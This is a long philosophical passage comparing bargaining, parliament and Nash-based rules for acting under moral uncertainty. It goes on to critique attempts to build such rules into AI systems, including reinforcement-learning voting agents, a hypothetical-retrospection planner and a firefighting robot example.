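The *Moral Marketplace Theory* of Kaczmarek and colleagues starts from proportionality but allows departures from it by agreement. It develops an idea from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), in which imaginary agents representing moral theories receive resources in proportion to the credence in each theory and then bargain.

In the donor case, we imagine that T1 and T2 each have a representative who cares only about value according to that theory. T1's representative receives 60% of the money and T2's receives 40%. If they make no deal, each gives everything to her favourite charity. This outcome, the *disagreement point*, is worth 6 on T1 and 4 on T2. No other division is better for both, because giving A more than 60% is worse on T2 and giving it less is worse on T1. The donor should therefore divide her money 60:40.

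Now add a charity C, which is worth 7 on both theories if it gets the whole gift. On both theories, giving everything to C is better than the 60:40 division, and so are many mixtures of C with A or B. To choose among them, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. We subtract each theory's value at the disagreement point from its value under the deal, and choose the deal with the largest product of these gains. This tends to favour equal gains. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

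If the donor gives a share a to A and the rest to C, the gift is worth 7 + 3a on T1 and 7 − 7a on T2. The product of the gains is

(1 + 3a)(3 − 7a) = 3 + 2a − 21a²,

which is largest when a = 1/21. She should therefore give about 95% to C and 5% to A. (Including B would make the product smaller.) For the person torn between fertility treatment and contraception, the same method recommends giving everything to bed nets.

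Nash showed that his is the only solution that satisfies four conditions. Rescaling one party's values must not change the result, and no other available deal may be better for one party and worse for none. Parties in identical positions must do equally well, and removing a deal the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice. The first condition means that the donor doesn't need k. Multiplying all of T2's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the best deal stays the same.

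For indivisible options, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the agent's credence in that representative's theory. In the mineshaft case, a coin toss between blocking A and blocking B is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree in advance to block neither. Susan's two representatives would agree to split the drug for the same reason.

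In George's case the representatives have nothing to agree on, so the agent has a 10% chance of having to push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues say one of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the agent takes whichever option is most likely to win it. Under this version, she should leave George alone.

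The second version has a drawback that they don't discuss. When two theories disagree about a choice between two options, their representatives can never make a deal, so the rule reduces to My Favourite Option and gives the same reckless verdicts when much more is at stake on the less probable theory.

The marketplace theory handles demandingness better than MEC. If Alice has 10% credence in Singer's view about giving, that view's representative controls 10% of her spare money. The representative of common-sense morality regards giving the rest away as optional, so Alice may keep it. MEC could well require her to give everything. The marketplace theory also limits a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes to a tiny share of her resources.

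### Lloyd's property rights

In the property rights approach, Lloyd extends the same idea to a person's whole life. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's working hours as well as her money, and can trade with the others. Suppose that her most important contribution would be working in climate research on one theory, and donating to global health on another. The first representative can buy working hours from the second, who can donate the proceeds to global health. Lloyd credits Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, with sketching some of these ideas in blog posts in 2016 and 2018.

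Representatives can also make contracts about the future. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. She can spend each of the first 100 on good D or good E, and each of the second 100 on E or F. A unit of D is worth 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, a unit of F is worth 1 on T1 and 10 on T2, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both.

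If each representative spends her half of the money each time, they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 750 in total on each theory. But if T2's representative lets the other decide how to spend all the money now in return for deciding later herself, they buy 100 units of D and 100 of F, which is worth 1,100 on each. Contracts like this would prevent many of the losses that agents suffer when they consider one choice at a time.

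Credences can change between the two purchases. Lloyd doesn't think a contract should give a theory lasting influence over someone who no longer believes it. So at each choice, we work out what the representatives would have agreed to if the agent had always had her present credences and evidence. She may still have to honour contracts about choices she never foresaw, which makes the theory hard to apply. Lloyd replies that its best rivals are complicated too, and that people could approximate it with a simpler rule.

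Lloyd also replaces Nash's solution with *Position Maximin*, which uses only each theory's ranking of the possible deals. Nash's method requires each theory to value a gamble at the expected value of its results, and some moral theories may be more cautious than that. To apply Position Maximin, we first list the deals that are no worse than the disagreement point on any theory and are not dominated by any other option. For each theory, we then score each deal by the fraction of listed deals that the theory ranks no higher. We choose the deal whose lowest score is highest.

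For the donor with charities A, B and C, the list runs from giving C six-sevenths and B one-seventh, the worst acceptable deal on T1, to giving C four-sevenths and A three-sevenths, the worst on T2. The donor should choose the midpoint, which gives C six-sevenths and A one-seventh, or about 14%. Nash's solution gives A 5%. Lloyd adopts Position Maximin only tentatively, and the donor has no obvious way to tell which figure is right.

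Lloyd's theory also implies that moral information can be worth paying for. Suppose an oracle will tell the donor which theory is true, for a fee that reduces the value of her gift by w. Each representative is certain that the oracle will support her own theory, so she expects the gift to be worth 10 − w. T1's representative agrees to pay the fee if that is more than 6, and T2's agrees if it is more than 4, so both agree if w is less than 4. MEC gives the same limit, because the donor's best option without the oracle has an EC of 6. In Lloyd's original numbers, the best possible gift is worth 12.5 of these units more than giving nothing, so under either rule the donor should be willing to spend up to 32% of her money on the oracle.

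### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, described an earlier model he had been developing with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

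Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% credence would always win, so its delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a small party worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never has to act on a less popular option that won by chance. Bostrom suggests that someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

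Newberry and Ord develop the model in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in a utilitarian view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, and 10% in one that counts all animals, including clams. The other 20% is in a view that forbids pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she should have the pork pie. Under My Favourite Option, she should have the linguine, which is 50% likely to be permissible.

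Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the lentils, because no delegate strongly objects to them. This is a guess, since they give no numbers for how much each theory favours one dish over another. But the forty delegates who want pork pie prefer linguine to lentils, and only the ten delegates for the view that counts all animals strongly object to eating clams. The example suggests that we can't predict what a parliament will do without a more precise account of bargaining.

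The donor's parliament is also hard to predict. If her 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2 make no deal, they expect a 60% chance that everything goes to A and a 40% chance that everything goes to B. Each theory gives that gamble the same expected value as a 60:40 split, so the delegates have no reason to prefer either. But their choice changes what the donor does. She splits the money if they agree to it, and otherwise A wins the vote and gets everything. The trick that protects her from an unlucky draw also removes the 40% chance that T2's delegates expected.

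Newberry and Ord acknowledge that majority votes can also form cycles like the one that trapped Ursula. A parliament that considers choices one at a time can then make a series of decisions that is worse according to every theory than another available series. A single vote on all the choices in a lifetime would prevent this, but no one could work out the result. They add that designing the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as designing the ideal government.

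### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the bargaining an exact form that doesn't rely on initial shares of a resource. Let dᵢ be the value of the disagreement point on theory Tᵢ. Among the options that are no worse than this point on any theory, the agent chooses the option a that maximises

(CW₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (CWₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ.

The exponents are her credences, so a more probable theory has more influence. Taking logarithms gives the same ranking in a more familiar form:

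Σᵢ pᵢ·log(CWᵢ(a) − dᵢ).

This is an average of a concave function of each theory's gains, so the rule is risk-averse across theories, like the square-root rule. A major advantage of the logarithm over the square root is that multiplying all of T2's values by k doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount, p₂·log k, to every option's score.

The rule does depend heavily on the disagreement point. On the donor's two theories, every division of the money between A and B has values that add up to 10. The best division therefore gives T1 its disagreement value plus 60% of whatever is left over:

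10x = d₁ + 0.6 × (10 − d₁ − d₂).

| Disagreement point | Value on T1 and T2 | Share given to A |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available result on each theory | 0, 0 | 60% |
| Lottery weighted by credence | 6, 4 | 60% |
| Doing nothing | −2.5, −2.5 | 65% |
| An equal division | 5, 5 | 50% |
| Last year's gift, if it all went to B | 0, 10 | 0% |

The value of −2.5 again comes from Lloyd's original numbers. As with the baselines for the covariance model, no obvious fact settles which point is right, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say we can only choose the one that gives the best results. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more principled answer, since property rights determine what each representative can do alone. But their answer assumes that each theory should start with a proportional share, which someone who doubts proportionality has no reason to accept.

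Lloyd objects that Nash bargaining also penalises cautious theories. Suppose that, on T1, giving A a share x of the money has value √x, so a guaranteed 36% is as good as a 60% chance of everything. With the lottery as the disagreement point, A's share falls from 60% to about 50%, because T1's representative will accept less to avoid the gamble. With the worst results as the disagreement point, it falls to about 43%. If the representatives start with shares of the money instead, they face no gamble, and A keeps its 60%.

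The rule also doesn't explain why people want to divide their money. It treats a 60:40 division as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to A, because the expected values are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. Lloyd is less sure that treating the two options as equal is implausible. But a coin toss wouldn't make the donor's gift any safer.

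Another difficulty is how much to decide at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. The table gives the value of each combination, first on total utilitarianism and then on common-sense morality.

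| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the choices separately, with the worst available results as the disagreement points, she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories because it follows each theory on the choice where that theory places the higher stakes.

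Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are whatever plans she can now decide on. She can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should. This seems right, but nobody can now decide on a plan for choices they don't yet foresee, and bargaining over those choices one at a time can still go badly.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the version published in 2024, they concluded that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

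### How the rules compare

The table also includes MEC for comparison. Its last column shows what happens when someone splits a theory into two versions that value all the options the same way.

| Rule | Needs a common scale? | Responds to stakes? | Does splitting a theory matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared portfolios | No | Only to whether harms offset | No |
| Fixed proportional split | No | No | No |
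| Moral Marketplace | No | Within each theory | Yes, when there is a deal to make |
| Property rights | No | Within each theory, including future choices | No |
| Moral parliament | No | Within each theory | No |
| Nash bargaining with credence exponents | No | Within each theory | No |
| MEC | Yes | Across theories | No |

The Moral Marketplace is sensitive to splitting because it uses the version of Nash's formula without exponents. The difference matters in the case with charity C, although Kaczmarek and colleagues call it unimportant for their purposes. Suppose T1 has two equivalent versions, each with credence 0.3. Their combined starting share is still 60%, but T1's gain now appears twice in the product, which becomes (1 + 3a)²(3 − 7a). The best share for A rises from 5% to about 17%. If the credences are added as exponents, splitting T1 has no effect, because two factors with exponents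 of 0.3 multiply to one with an exponent of 0.6. The donor should then give A about 12%.

"Within each theory" means that a representative can give way on choices that matter less according to her theory and insist on those that matter more. This requires several options or several choices. In a single choice between two options, none of the bargaining rules can take into account that the choice is trivial according to one theory and grave according to another.

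Nash bargaining with exponents is not completely immune to fanaticism either. Suppose an agent has only two options and divides her credence between two theories, giving one of them 1%. The first option is worth 1 on the unlikely theory and 0 on the likely one, and the second option reverses these values. If the disagreement point is worth 0 on the unlikely theory and −200 on the likely one, Nash bargaining selects the first option. The likely theory's representative has so much to lose from disagreement that she accepts a very bad deal.

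### Whether splitting does less good

If the theories share a scale, dividing the money 60:40 lowers the donor's EC from 6 to 5.2. The loss is much larger when the stakes are unequal. If T2's stakes are ten times as large, the 60:40 division has an EC of 19.6, while giving everything to B has an EC of 40. Even the mineshaft case is awkward for its inventors, who value a giraffe's life at 1 on both views. On that common scale, the agreed option of blocking neither shaft has an EC of 12, while blocking shaft B has an EC of 12.5.

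Lloyd replies that this drawback is an illusion, because theories have no common scale. When people say that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights, he takes them to mean that its wrongness is then a larger multiple of the wrongness of some standard act, such as killing a human being. Each multiple is measured within a single theory, so the remark involves no comparison between theories.

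That is a good account of many such remarks, but it is less convincing for theories that overlap. Lloyd considers two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. He suggests that saving a human life could matter more on the form that counts only humans, because nothing else competes with it. But it seems natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both, since counting animals too doesn't seem to reduce the value of a human life, just as beauty didn't reduce the value of pleasure for Clara.

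A different reply accepts the comparison but denies that the donor should maximise the average. Lloyd points out that someone who bets repeatedly on a die can expect her luck to even out, so the bets with the highest expected value will almost certainly leave her better off in the long run. Moral luck doesn't even out this way, because if the donor gives everything to A each year and T2 is true, she makes the same mistake every year. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise think that a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise between her theories rather than the best gamble.

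The point about luck is correct, but it doesn't show that she should divide her money. Some empirical gambles also happen only once, or depend on a single fact that never changes, and most decision theorists would still maximise expected utility in those cases. A donor who is confident that the stakes are equal therefore needs a further reason to accept an EC of 5.2 instead of 6, such as a considered aversion to moral risk. If she has no idea how the stakes compare, she can't calculate how much EC she loses by dividing the money, and a 60:40 division is a reasonable way to take both theories seriously.

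## Building these rules into machines

A donor who applies any of these rules already has her own credences and understanding of each theory, but a machine's designers must supply both as numbers. They have to choose the theories, decide how much weight each one gets, and find a way to calculate the value of any action under each theory, including actions they didn't anticipate.

### Whose credences

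The weights can come from a designer's own beliefs, a survey of stakeholders or expert opinion. Kyle Bogosian, who proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality, suggested weighting each theory by the proportion of philosophers who endorse it. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites a survey in which 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology (ethics based on duties) and 37% virtue ethics. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) instead represents society's moral differences by grouping people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. TU Delft illustrates this approach with an AI system in charge of transport policy.

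A designer's credence in a moral theory can equal the share of people who accept it, but the two change for different reasons. If she finds a decisive argument against deontology, she should lower her credence in it at once, but the share of people who accept it will change only when they change their minds. Sepielli's point that theories can't be treated unfairly doesn't apply when a weight of 0.31 stands for 31% of the people a machine will affect, because people can be. Proportional division is hard to justify as a response to one person's doubts but may be easier to justify as fairness to a minority.

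### Bogosian's framework and a test of it

Bogosian argued that a machine built on a single theory would probably be built on the wrong one, and that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate. As Takeshita and colleagues describe it, his framework has four steps:

1. Merge all the theories that share a scale into one, using a credence-weighted average.
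2. Give each purely ordinal theory Borda scores.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a representative set of actions.
4. Multiply by the credences, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total.

This is close to what MacAskill and colleagues recommend, except that they combine all the theories in one step so that losing support can't make an option win.

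Takeshita and colleagues put the framework into practice by training separate versions of a language model, DeBERTa-v3, on moral judgements meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They then combined the models, giving each theory equal weight. On a test of common-sense morality, the separate models were right 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, respectively, and the combination 82.3%.

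That improvement is weak evidence for MEC. Averaging several imperfect predictors often makes them more accurate, whatever they are predicting, and a good theory may have reason to depart from common sense. The training data were only loosely based on the theories. For the utilitarian set, crowdworkers judged the wellbeing of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

In a second test, three philosophy doctoral students looked at 16 pairs of actions. They found the combined model's output consistent with their own judgements for 14 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, a system trained directly on common-sense judgements. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

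Takeshita and colleagues had trouble choosing a representative set of actions, so they normalised over the available ones. When there are only two, this erases differences in stakes. If each pair counts as a complete set of options, the combined model chooses whichever action at least two of the three theories favour. The comparison with Delphi may therefore have tested majority voting more than MEC.

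### Training an agent on several theories

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, show how to use MEC as the reward. When an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, it receives

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ·Wᵢ(s, a, s′),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of that step on the theory. An ordinary learning algorithm can then do the rest.

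The difficulty is the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman built small grid worlds in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch in time and diverts it towards one bystander. They scored the options as follows.

| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |

With equal credences, diverting the trolley earns the higher reward if X is more than 2 under the first version of deontology, and if X is more than 11 under the second. The two versions rank the options the same way, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that anything makes one scale more correct than the other. They therefore replace the weighted reward with two voting systems.

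In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory. Each network has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Through training, each network learns to vote in the way that gets the best results by its own theory. The method is named after Nash's idea of equilibrium, not his bargaining solution.

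This removes the scale but brings back old problems. In a single trolley case, each network puts all its votes on its top-ranked action, so the more probable theory always wins, whatever the value of X. When two consecutive trolley cases shared one budget of votes, and the networks had no information about how many people the second would involve, they learned to save votes if the first case was minor, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

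Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another grid world, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. These options are worth −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting the trolley seems a good compromise, like splitting the drug between Susan's patients. But apart from minor artefacts, the agent only pushed the man or did nothing.

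The second system, *variance voting*, uses variance normalisation. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent may meet, instead of recalculating it for each choice. This keeps some information about stakes that the narrow approach loses. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two options, credences are equal, and X is spread evenly between 1 and 10. The standard deviation is then about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so the agent should divert the trolley if

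(X − 1)/2.6 > 1/0.5,

or when X is more than about 6.2. Multiplying deontology's values by 10 doesn't affect this threshold. In the experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single case, and it chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

Its weakness is that irrelevant options can change its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. In the simplified version with five people on the track, utilitarianism needs a credence of about 0.57 to prevail without the doomsday action and about 0.89 with it. The migraine research on Abdullah's list of grants had a similar effect. Deleting dominated options would solve the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that doomsday would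 no longer be dominated if a third theory favoured it, even one with very little credence.

Sequences of actions create a problem that philosophers' examples usually leave out. In one grid world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. If it lies and then doesn't push him, it has broken a duty and saved nobody. Q-learning, a standard method, often produced this result because it estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Deontology won the vote at that step instead. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by estimating each action's value under each theory from what the combined system would actually do next.

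They also considered letting a theory control the agent with a probability equal to its credence. This lottery looks harmless in a single choice, such as whether to push George, but is much more dangerous in a machine that may make thousands of decisions. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, and the program draws a theory at random at every step, a shutdown becomes more likely than not after about 700 steps.

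These experiments show how the rules behave, but they are not evidence that the rules would work in a realistic setting. The grids were tiny, Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the values by hand, and they trained each system only once per test. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases they reported the result they thought most representative.

### Ranking theories instead of weighting them

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) do not use credences in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, and a higher-ranked theory takes absolute priority over a lower-ranked one. To choose between plans when theories are tied, Kolker and colleagues adapt the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of *hypothetical retrospection*, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome.

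The example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission, or wait two hours for a delivery. The simpler version of the case uses the following probabilities and counts each death as −10.

| Outcome | Steal now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | 0 |
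| Both die | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected utility | −5 | −8.4 |

The program treats each possible outcome of a plan as an argument for that plan. An outcome of one plan *attacks* an outcome of another, according to some theory, if it is better on that theory and its plan also had the better prospects beforehand. A higher-ranked theory can block the attack if it prefers the plan under attack. A plan's *non-acceptability* is then

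Σₕ P(h) × (number of attacks on h),

where h stands for each way the plan could turn out. The program chooses the plan with the lowest total.

If utilitarianism is the only theory and these are the only two plans, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because whenever Hal waits and dies, he could have done better by stealing, which had better prospects. Stealing scores 0, even though it might kill both of them, because Hal had no better plan at the time. The procedure is attractive because it distinguishes bad luck from bad judgement.

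If we add an absolute rule against stealing, with the same rank, every outcome of stealing is open to attack, so that plan scores at least 1 and waiting becomes the better of the two. But an attack shows only that one outcome is worse than another, not how much worse. A rule against borrowing a pen without asking would have counted just as heavily against saving Hal's life. The method therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, but it also can't take into account that far more is at stake on one of them. Its results also depend on how finely we divide theories. Splitting utilitarianism into two equally ranked versions doubles its attacks, and the method has no credences that could be divided between the versions to offset this.

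Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version of the case, with a choice every ten minutes until a delivery after 200 minutes. A separate theory covered each person's life.

| Theories and ranks | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Same, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Same, but the ban allows stealing with compensation | Steal and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |
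| Carla's life ranked first | Wait | 0 |

Hal tries to steal here despite the ban because he will usually die before he finds the insulin, so the plan seldom ends in a theft. Under absolute priority, shown in the last row, he has to stay at home because stealing would put Carla at some risk, even though he has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. Few people who rank one theory above another would accept that result.

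The planner can also include ordinary goals. An investment system that maximised moral value might give money to charity until the business went bankrupt, so Kolker and colleagues set a budget for how much a plan may cost. The budget simply stipulates how much morality can demand, and someone still has to choose the figure. The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of state and time and took less than a tenth of a second to solve. But because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, Kolker and colleagues recommend the current version only for small problems.

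### Weights that change with the context

In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil argue that a machine shouldn't weight ethical theories the same way in every situation. People usually give their moral views on simplified cases that specify the consequences, whereas a robot has to predict them, often badly. Rules may also fail in situations that nobody foresaw. A rule against vehicles in a park, for instance, shouldn't stop an ambulance. Szabo and Modgil therefore set the weights separately for each action, lowering a theory's weight where it is unreliable.

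Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can deal with only one fire. It predicts that the blockade will last, but it lacks the time and computing power to make that prediction reliable.

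For each action x and theory t, they choose a reliability factor g(x, t) that is above 0 and at most 1. One of their two methods multiplies the original credence c(t) by this factor and rescales the results to sum to 1:

cₓ(t) = g(x, t)·c(t) / Σᵤ g(x, u)·c(u).

Suppose the original credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows general rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Act utilitarianism has a factor of 0.1 for both rooms, because it always depends on FROBO's calculations. Two-level utilitarianism has a factor of 0.1 for the left room but 1 for the right, where a simple rule about saving lives applies. Multiplying each credence by its factor gives 0.06 and 0.04 for the left room, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 when rescaled to sum to 1. For the right room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which gives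 weights of about 0.13 and 0.87.

| Theory | Left: value | Left: weight | Right: value | Right: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted score | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

FROBO goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates *weak Pareto*, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better on every theory. The adjustment for context causes the violation. With the original weights for both rooms, the left room would win by 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same violation can occur with any adjustment that can produce every possible set of weights, if the rule for combining theories is sufficiently responsive to those weights, as MEC is.

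They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a higher proportion of men than of women overall, although most of its largest departments admitted a higher proportion of women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Similarly, each room's score averages over the theories in a different mixture.

But this comparison seems to count against them. The usual lesson of the Berkeley case is that the overall rates were misleading because men and women had applied to different mixtures of departments. By the same reasoning, we should distrust FROBO's overall scores and look at each theory separately, and both favour the left room.

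The adjusted weights also make the verdict depend on the zero point of each theory's scale. If we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's values, its ranking and the difference between the rooms stay the same. But the left room now scores 2.80 and the right room 2.74, so FROBO goes left. Ordinary MEC doesn't have this problem, because it gives a theory the same weight for every option. The adjusted weights also can't be probabilities that a theory is true, since that probability can't depend on which room FROBO is considering.

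Szabo and Modgil are right, though, that the two theories agree only because both rely on the same shaky prediction, so the agreement deserves little trust. We can allow for this without changing the credences. Let q be the probability that the blockade continues, and suppose that saving the insulin is worth nothing on either theory if it ends. The left room then scores 0.6q + 0.4 × 4q = 2.2q, while the right room still scores 1.2, so FROBO should go right if q is below about 55%. Below that threshold, two-level utilitarianism also favours the right room, so the theories no longer agree and going right does not violate weak Pareto.

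This repair requires a usable estimate of q, and a robot with little computing power may not have one. A reliability factor could then serve as a crude substitute. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either of the ways they describe, or that machines should.

Szabo and Modgil also imagine a holiday assistant that learns its user's values through conversation. Sally prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she usually insists on good-value hotels, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. They describe this as a change in her moral credences. A more natural description is that she cares about both value and sustainability but the hotel matters less on this trip, so she needn't have changed her mind about any moral theory.

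### Guidance in words

Developers can also guide large language models in ordinary language. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, and to revise principles and intuitions in light of each other. The constitution also sets a few absolute prohibitions that the model should not weigh against anything else.

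This is advice about moral reasoning, not a rule for combining theories. It provides no list of theories, no credences and no common scale, so nobody could use it to calculate how the donor should divide her money. It may suit a system that faces questions its designers didn't anticipate, but it makes the system harder to check. An engineer can find the number that sent FROBO into the wrong room, but with a language model she can only test how it behaves across many cases and infer how it weighs different views.

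None of the formal systems described here uses covariances between theories. Ecoffet and Lehman, like Takeshita and colleagues, divide each theory's values by their standard deviation across actions, which puts the theories on one scale but doesn't penalise an action for being good on one theory and bad on another. Kolker and colleagues count attacks, and Szabo and Modgil change the weights in an average. A program that already had credences and comparable values could calculate the covariances of a few dozen options almost instantly, but its designers would first have to supply the comparisons of units and levels that the covariance model needs. Most of these systems exist because their designers didn't think they could make those comparisons.
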